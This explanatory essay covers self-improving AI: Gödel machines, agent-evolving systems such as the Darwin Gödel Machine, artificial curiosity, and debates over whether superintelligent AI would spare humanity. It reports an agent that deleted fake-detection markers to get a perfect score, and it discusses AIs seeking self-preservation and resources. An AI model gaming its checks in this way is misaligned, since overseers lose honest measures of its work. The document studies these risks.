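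The constant c is a bigger problem. Suppose it is 10^30 steps. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would need over 30,000 years to get through them. For 1,000 cities, the n^5 method needs 10^15 steps, which the same computer would finish in a millisecond. The method would need 10^30 steps only if there were a million cities.

Even 10^30 is an optimistic estimate of the constant. In Hutter's formula, the constant more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof, so 10^30 allows a proof of roughly 80 bits, or ten characters of text. Schmidhuber puts such constants typically far above 10^1000. If the constant were 10^1000 steps, n^5 would not match it until the problem had 10^200 cities, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Schmidhuber says in the interview that almost all problems are large enough to make the constant negligible. This is true of the infinite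 list of possible problems, but not of any problem that people will ever pose.

One advantage of a Gödel machine is that it can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, whereas Hutter's is fixed. But it must first find the proof for that replacement with the slow searcher.

Because of these overheads, Schmidhuber's lab also worked on recurrent neural networks, such as the LSTM. Training improves them by small local adjustments, with no guarantee of finding the best program. He told Fridman there was very little theory behind the best practical systems of the day. He expected a theory of optimal problem solving with limited resources to emerge eventually, perhaps after "a few little tiny twists" to the existing one.

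### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

A Gödel machine must reject any rewrite that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber grants that in some worlds the machine would never prove any rewrite useful. This doesn't trouble him, because if there is no proof that a rewrite helps, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof, as when an engineer tests a change to a program and keeps it if the results look good.

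Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named a more specific difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine acts only when its axioms prove that an action is good, and it is considering a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Because the machine can't foresee everything the successor will do, it needs to prove a general principle before approving it, that any action these axioms prove to be good is in fact good. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The machine would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which leaves little point in building something smarter.

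The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, and eventually the axioms would have no strength left. Loosening the rule creates a different problem. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe an agent that has to complete a task at some point. It reasons that it can safely wait because its next version will make sure the task gets done. Each later version reasons the same way, so the task is never done.

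Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle in their formal models, but they considered these only a partial solution and left the case of probabilistic reasoning open. Schmidhuber had suggested that real hardware makes errors, so the machine's theorems would only ever be probable, and that this avoids some consistency problems. He didn't work out whether it would let a machine rely on its successor. Hutter's narrower version largely avoids the problem, because the machine doesn't have to rely on any new judgment if the new program provably gives the same answers as the old one.

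### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took an engineering approach because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another.

The system starts with a single agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Each round, it picks an agent from an archive. Given that agent's logs from past tasks, a language model suggests a new feature, which the agent writes into its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one later.

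After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, among other things, to replace single passages instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19 to 59.5 percent on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress soon tapered off. This suggests the agents were getting better at improving agents, as well as at the test.

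This is still only partial meta-learning by Schmidhuber's standard, because the language model and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed.

In one experiment, the language model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. The software added markers to the log of every real tool call, and the scoring program looked for those markers in the model's text as a sign of faking. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the scoring program found no sign of faking. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't.

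Testing, unlike a proof, does not guarantee that an accepted change is an improvement, even by the system's own measure, because a good result on a few tasks may be luck or may not carry over to others. But a proof would not have prevented this cheating, because a Gödel machine whose goal was that score could have proved that deleting the markers would raise it.

### Judging agents by their descendants

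Schmidhuber also co-authored the paper on a successor to this system, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. In it, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's test score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation for the Darwin system was only 0.29. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* instead chooses which agent to develop further by the pass rate of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 10 out of 40, while agent B passes 4 out of 10 and its descendants pass 24 out of 40. A has the better score, but its family passes 32 percent of tests and B's passes 56 percent, so B is more likely to be chosen. The family pass rate had a correlation of 0.78 with the later success of descendants.

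It also restores part of the original idea, that a rewrite's value includes the later rewrites it makes possible. Wang and colleagues proved that anyone who knew the true long-run value of each family could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove much of what made the problem hard, because Schmidhuber had designed his machine for a single life in which searching takes time away from earning reward. The working system also has only an estimate of the true value.

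The Huxley version's clearest gain over the Darwin version is in efficiency. Starting from the same agent and with the same number of tests, it used 517 hours of processor time instead of 1,231. It also solved two more of the 60 tasks, 56.7 percent against 53.3 percent. A longer run produced an agent that solved 40.1 percent of 207 tasks from outside the benchmark it had trained on. Its starting version solved 34.8 percent, and the best human-designed agent using the same model solved 39.6 percent, or one task fewer. The main text reports no cheating, though it warns that agents can become too closely fitted to a benchmark.

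Both systems had their agents learn from one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or study another agent's attempt at the same task. This method raised a small Qwen model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the program around the model. The three papers used different language models, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which brings it closer to what Schmidhuber meant by meta-learning.

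### Theorem provers since 2018

Better theorem provers might seem to make the original design feasible. In 2018 Schmidhuber told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the best provers were logic programs, not neural networks, and that they outdid most mathematics students in their first or second semester. Neural networks have since far surpassed that level. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

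Logic programs still check each proof, so nobody has to trust the neural network that proposed it. A Gödel machine could divide the work the same way. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, so a neural network could search for proofs while a simple checker preserved the theorem's guarantee.

The harder part is writing the axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. To prove that a rewrite will make a coding agent more useful, someone would need axioms about what users will ask for and how their software will behave. If one of those axioms is wrong, the checker can approve a harmful rewrite even though the proof is valid. Hutter's version needs no axioms about the outside world, because the proof only has to show that a new program gives the same answers in less time. Better theorem provers will therefore probably be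 useful for Hutter's version first.

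## Artificial curiosity, and the forecast that superintelligence will leave humans alone

Someone has to write down a Gödel machine's goal before it can start. Since 1990 Schmidhuber has also built agents that find their own things to do, because they earn reward for learning. He expects future superintelligent AIs to be curious in the same way, and therefore to get bored with humans.

### Reward for bits saved

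The agent has two parts that learn. A model predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and so compresses its history. A controller chooses the actions, using reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, bases the controller's intrinsic reward on the model's improvement:

intrinsic reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits needed to describe everything the agent has observed, including the bits for the model itself. Both models have to describe the same history, because new observations add bits and could make an agent that had learned something appear to have got worse.

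Suppose the agent watches three screens, and each shows it 1,000 bits:

| Screen | Bits under the old model | Bits under the new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, as it always is | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar 50-bit pattern, shown 20 times | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |

The black screen and the noise earn no reward, because the model can already predict the first and nobody can learn to predict the second. The third screen earns a large reward, but only the first time. If the same pattern comes back the next day, the model predicts it from the start, and its description can hardly be shortened further. An agent rewarded for having short descriptions, instead of for shortening them, could just keep watching the black screen.

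The controller can learn where to look for this reward. In an example from Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

Schmidhuber thinks the same formula explains why people enjoy music, jokes and science. He learned to juggle after the age of 25, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He concedes that such evidence is anecdotal. To test the theory, he proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learn to predict a sequence, and checking whether the ratings peak when their predictions are improving fastest.

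### From prediction errors to PowerPlay

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their model's prediction errors. He assumed that a model with large errors would go on to reduce them. This assumption fails for noise, because the errors stay large forever and the agent keeps returning to the noise for reward.

In 1991 Schmidhuber switched to rewarding improvement in the model. A second network learned to predict how much the model would change, and noise scored low because it barely changed the model. A 1995 version measured how far each observation shifted the model's probabilities. In 1997 he had two programs bet on the results of experiments, and the one that predicted wrongly lost reward to the other. The 2010 theory treats these systems as practical approximations of one principle. They had to approximate it because testing two models on an agent's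 whole history takes longer as the history grows.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, takes a different approach, in which the system invents its own problems. It searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and accepts the pair if

- the old solver can't do the task,
- the changed solver can, and
- the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

It takes the first pair it can find and verify, which favors easy tasks. At first, copying an input to the output might count as a new task. Once the solver can copy any input, copying another one no longer counts.

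Fridman asked whether such a system would get stuck on trivial problems, as some academics do. Schmidhuber said no, because each new task must be one the solver can't already do. In his paper he was more cautious, writing that a long supply of easy tasks may keep PowerPlay from learning hard ones, at least for a while, though he expected the supply to run out soon on general-purpose hardware. He also left open when self-invented tasks help with the problems people want solved.

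### An agent paid only in information

Hutter's equivalent is the knowledge-seeking agent, which he credited on air to Laurent Orseau, a colleague at DeepMind. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" that needs no teacher. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but its only reward is information.

The first version had the same weakness as Schmidhuber's 1990 agents. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories of its world, and pressing a button would show which is right. Next to the button is an untuned television that displays 8 random bits at every step.

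| What counts as information | Pressing the button | Each step of watching television |
|---|---|---|
| How unpredictable the observation is | 1 bit, once | 8 bits |
| How much the observation changes the agent's beliefs | 1 bit, once | 0 bits |

An agent that uses the first measure, unpredictability, will watch random static on a television forever. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, put a source of noise beside the starting square of a small grid world. The agents that sought unpredictability stopped exploring and kept observing the noise, while the one that sought changes in its beliefs ignored it.

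Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, applied the second measure, which Schmidhuber had used in 1995, to the universal distribution. Schmidhuber's agent can earn reward by reanalyzing old observations, because a better model may reveal a pattern it had missed. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent has unlimited computing power and already finds every pattern in its observations, so it has to collect new ones to earn reward.

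In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau pointed out an advantage that an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge has over AIXI. An agent can fake a reward by tampering with the signal, but it can't fake knowledge, because it would already know anything it planted for itself to find. The knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting rewards, since it collects them by exploring. According to Hutter, this makes it possible to prove much stronger results than for AIXI.

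Hutter brought up this agent when Fridman asked where rewards come from. He imagined people who wanted to create a new species of intelligent beings and put them on another planet, where nobody would reward them. He called the agent "the optimal scientist" and said it would have many instrumental goals. It would protect itself, because it couldn't learn if it were dead. It would build helpers if they brought in more information, and explore space if necessary.

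### The forecast

Schmidhuber's forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast has six premises:

1. Within a few decades, AIs will solve almost every important kind of problem better than humans do.
2. Nearly all energy and matter are somewhere other than Earth. The rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy.
3. AIs will be curious, and they will expand into space, building robots and self-replicating factories.
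4. At first, life and the civilization that produced them will fascinate them.
5. Once they understand life, they will lose interest in it.
6. After that, the most interesting sources of information will be other AIs.

He concluded that there seems to be "some sort of protection through lack of interest", at least in the long run.

The first premise looks stronger now than it did in 2018, when Schmidhuber could still say that logic programs were the best theorem provers. The second follows from geometry, since Earth covers only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the sun and nearly all sunlight misses it.

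The fifth premise puts the reward formula into words. As an AI's model of humans improves, there are fewer bits left to save, and the reward for studying them falls toward zero. The formula implies that boredom would come sooner than Schmidhuber said, because a curious agent moves on as soon as something else offers more progress for the same effort. It might therefore lose interest in humans while it still understood them poorly. The sixth premise also fits the formula, since other AIs would keep producing new patterns as they learned and invented.

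### Would AIs have this kind of curiosity?

The formula describes agents designed to receive this reward. Developers train language models to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Neither kind of training rewards a model for choosing experiments that would teach it something.

Schmidhuber told Fridman that curiosity doesn't have to be built in, because a machine that solves many kinds of problems will discover that it is useful. This is plausible, and AIXI explores for the same reason. But an agent that is curious for the sake of another goal pays attention to whatever that goal requires. For example, an AI that wanted people's approval would have reason to keep watching and influencing them long after it understood them. Even in Schmidhuber's framework, designers can add intrinsic reward to ordinary reward, and an agent with both may have reasons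 besides curiosity to stay involved with humans.

Expansion requires much weaker assumptions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve it. The third premise could therefore hold for many kinds of AI whose interest in humans does not follow Schmidhuber's formula.

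The fourth premise is less comforting than it sounds, because the formula counts the bits an experiment saves but not what the experiment does to its subject. Biologists, for example, are fascinated by mice but kill large numbers of them. A curious AI would have some reason to keep humans alive, since dead humans produce no new data and Earth is complicated enough to be worth studying for a long time. But Schmidhuber expects the protection to begin when the AI loses interest, and this reason would no longer apply then.

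### Would indifference protect anyone?

Fridman compared future AIs to ants, which mostly deal with each other rather than with people. The comparison is less reassuring if humans are the ants, because builders destroy anthills without taking any interest in ants.

AIs would start out on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations already are. Even if most resources are elsewhere, the nearest ones are useful first. Schmidhuber's phrase "in the long run" doesn't cover this early period. Later, if AIs surrounded the sun with solar collectors, they would block Earth's sunlight unless they deliberately left a gap.

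Eliezer Yudkowsky takes up this case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). To leave a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth, the AIs would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output, roughly the inverse of Schmidhuber's two-billion figure. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault would hardly notice losing that amount, but that doesn't mean he would send it to anyone who asks. They would need to offer him something in return or give him a reason to care. Yudkowsky argues that humans would have nothing to trade that a superintelligence couldn't get more efficiently without them.

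Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the title claims too much. The essay argues that AIs would not spare humans for the sake of trade, but leaves open whether they might want to do so for another reason. Paul Christiano had suggested one in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares. If keeping humanity alive takes so few resources, an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to do it, and training on human data might produce that much concern. Soares doubted that the AI would care about people as they are and what they want. It might instead care about something only loosely similar, and could satisfy that concern without leaving humans alone.

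Christiano's argument is a serious reply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support Schmidhuber's forecast. It depends on AIs that still care a little about humans, and the AIs he describes no longer do. An AI that is completely indifferent to humans has no reason to give up even one part in two billion.

Schmidhuber also expects trillions of different kinds of AI to compete in niches that appear and disappear quickly. If just one of them has a use for Earth, the others' boredom won't protect humans unless those other AIs are willing to stop it. An AI that left resources unused would also be at a disadvantage against its competitors.

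Schmidhuber had given a warning of his own in the PowerPlay paper seven years before the interview, though he did not mention it on the podcast. He advised against letting a general version of PowerPlay loose on a computer network where it might control physical devices and acquire more resources. He compared its drive to that of people who seek power once they have met their basic needs, and wrote that this kind of curiosity "may conflict with human intentions on occasion".

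### How far AIs could spread

Schmidhuber calls the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, one eon. He expects AIs to fill the visible universe within a few eons, traveling by radio from senders to receivers. He named the speed of light as a limit, but the accelerating expansion of space sets a stricter one, because distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything leaving now to reach them.

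According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the observable universe extends about 46.4 billion light-years in every direction, but a signal sent today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, or 4.5 percent of the volume. The AIs would reach even less, because something slower than light has to deliver the first receivers.

AIs from Earth therefore can't fill the visible universe unless others spread from civilizations elsewhere. Schmidhuber thinks humans may be the first civilization, at least within the few hundred million light-years that he says astronomers can observe reliably. As a boy he wondered whether the voids between galaxy clusters were places where civilizations were using up all the starlight, until he learned that gravity explains the voids. Later he considered a similar explanation for dark matter, but he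 couldn't explain why our own galaxy still has so many visible stars.

Finding no sign of other civilizations is some evidence that humans are first, but the evidence is weaker for distant regions. Light from a galaxy 300 million light-years away shows it as it was 300 million years ago, so a civilization that began expanding there since then would still be invisible from Earth.

### Fridman's questions, and what both guests have said since

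Fridman asked Schmidhuber about existential threat and whether superintelligent systems might swallow up civilization. Schmidhuber said maybe they wouldn't, but he would be surprised if humans were the last step in the evolution of the universe. Fridman didn't ask what would happen to humans at the next step. He recalled Schmidhuber's earlier comment about AIs losing interest in people, called it "quite elegant", and asked how we know that greater intelligences aren't already out there. Schmidhuber replied with his full forecast, and the two discussed aliens until the end of the interview. The only catastrophe Schmidhuber warned about was nuclear war, which would matter more if humans are the first intelligent species.

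Fridman never asked Hutter about extinction. When Hutter described an agent that would preserve itself, build helpers and need nothing from people, Fridman asked whether it might get stuck in the library of all possible books. Hutter then brought up the noisy television, and they went on to discuss curiosity in children.

Schmidhuber's position has changed little. In an interview with *The Guardian* in May 2023, he still expected AIs to surpass humans and pay them no attention. He said that nobody can stop AI's progress and that nuclear bombs worried him much more than AI did. He argued that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier, and that people can also use AI against those who misuse it.

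Hutter has moved further, mostly through his research. In 2022, he, Cohen and Osborne warned about agents that tamper with their own reward. His 2024 textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, has a chapter on safety.

He has also studied how curiosity can endanger the agent itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable world. Such an agent must keep exploring in case it has missed something better. If some mistakes are fatal, the agent will therefore almost certainly make one eventually, or lose the ability to act. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor.
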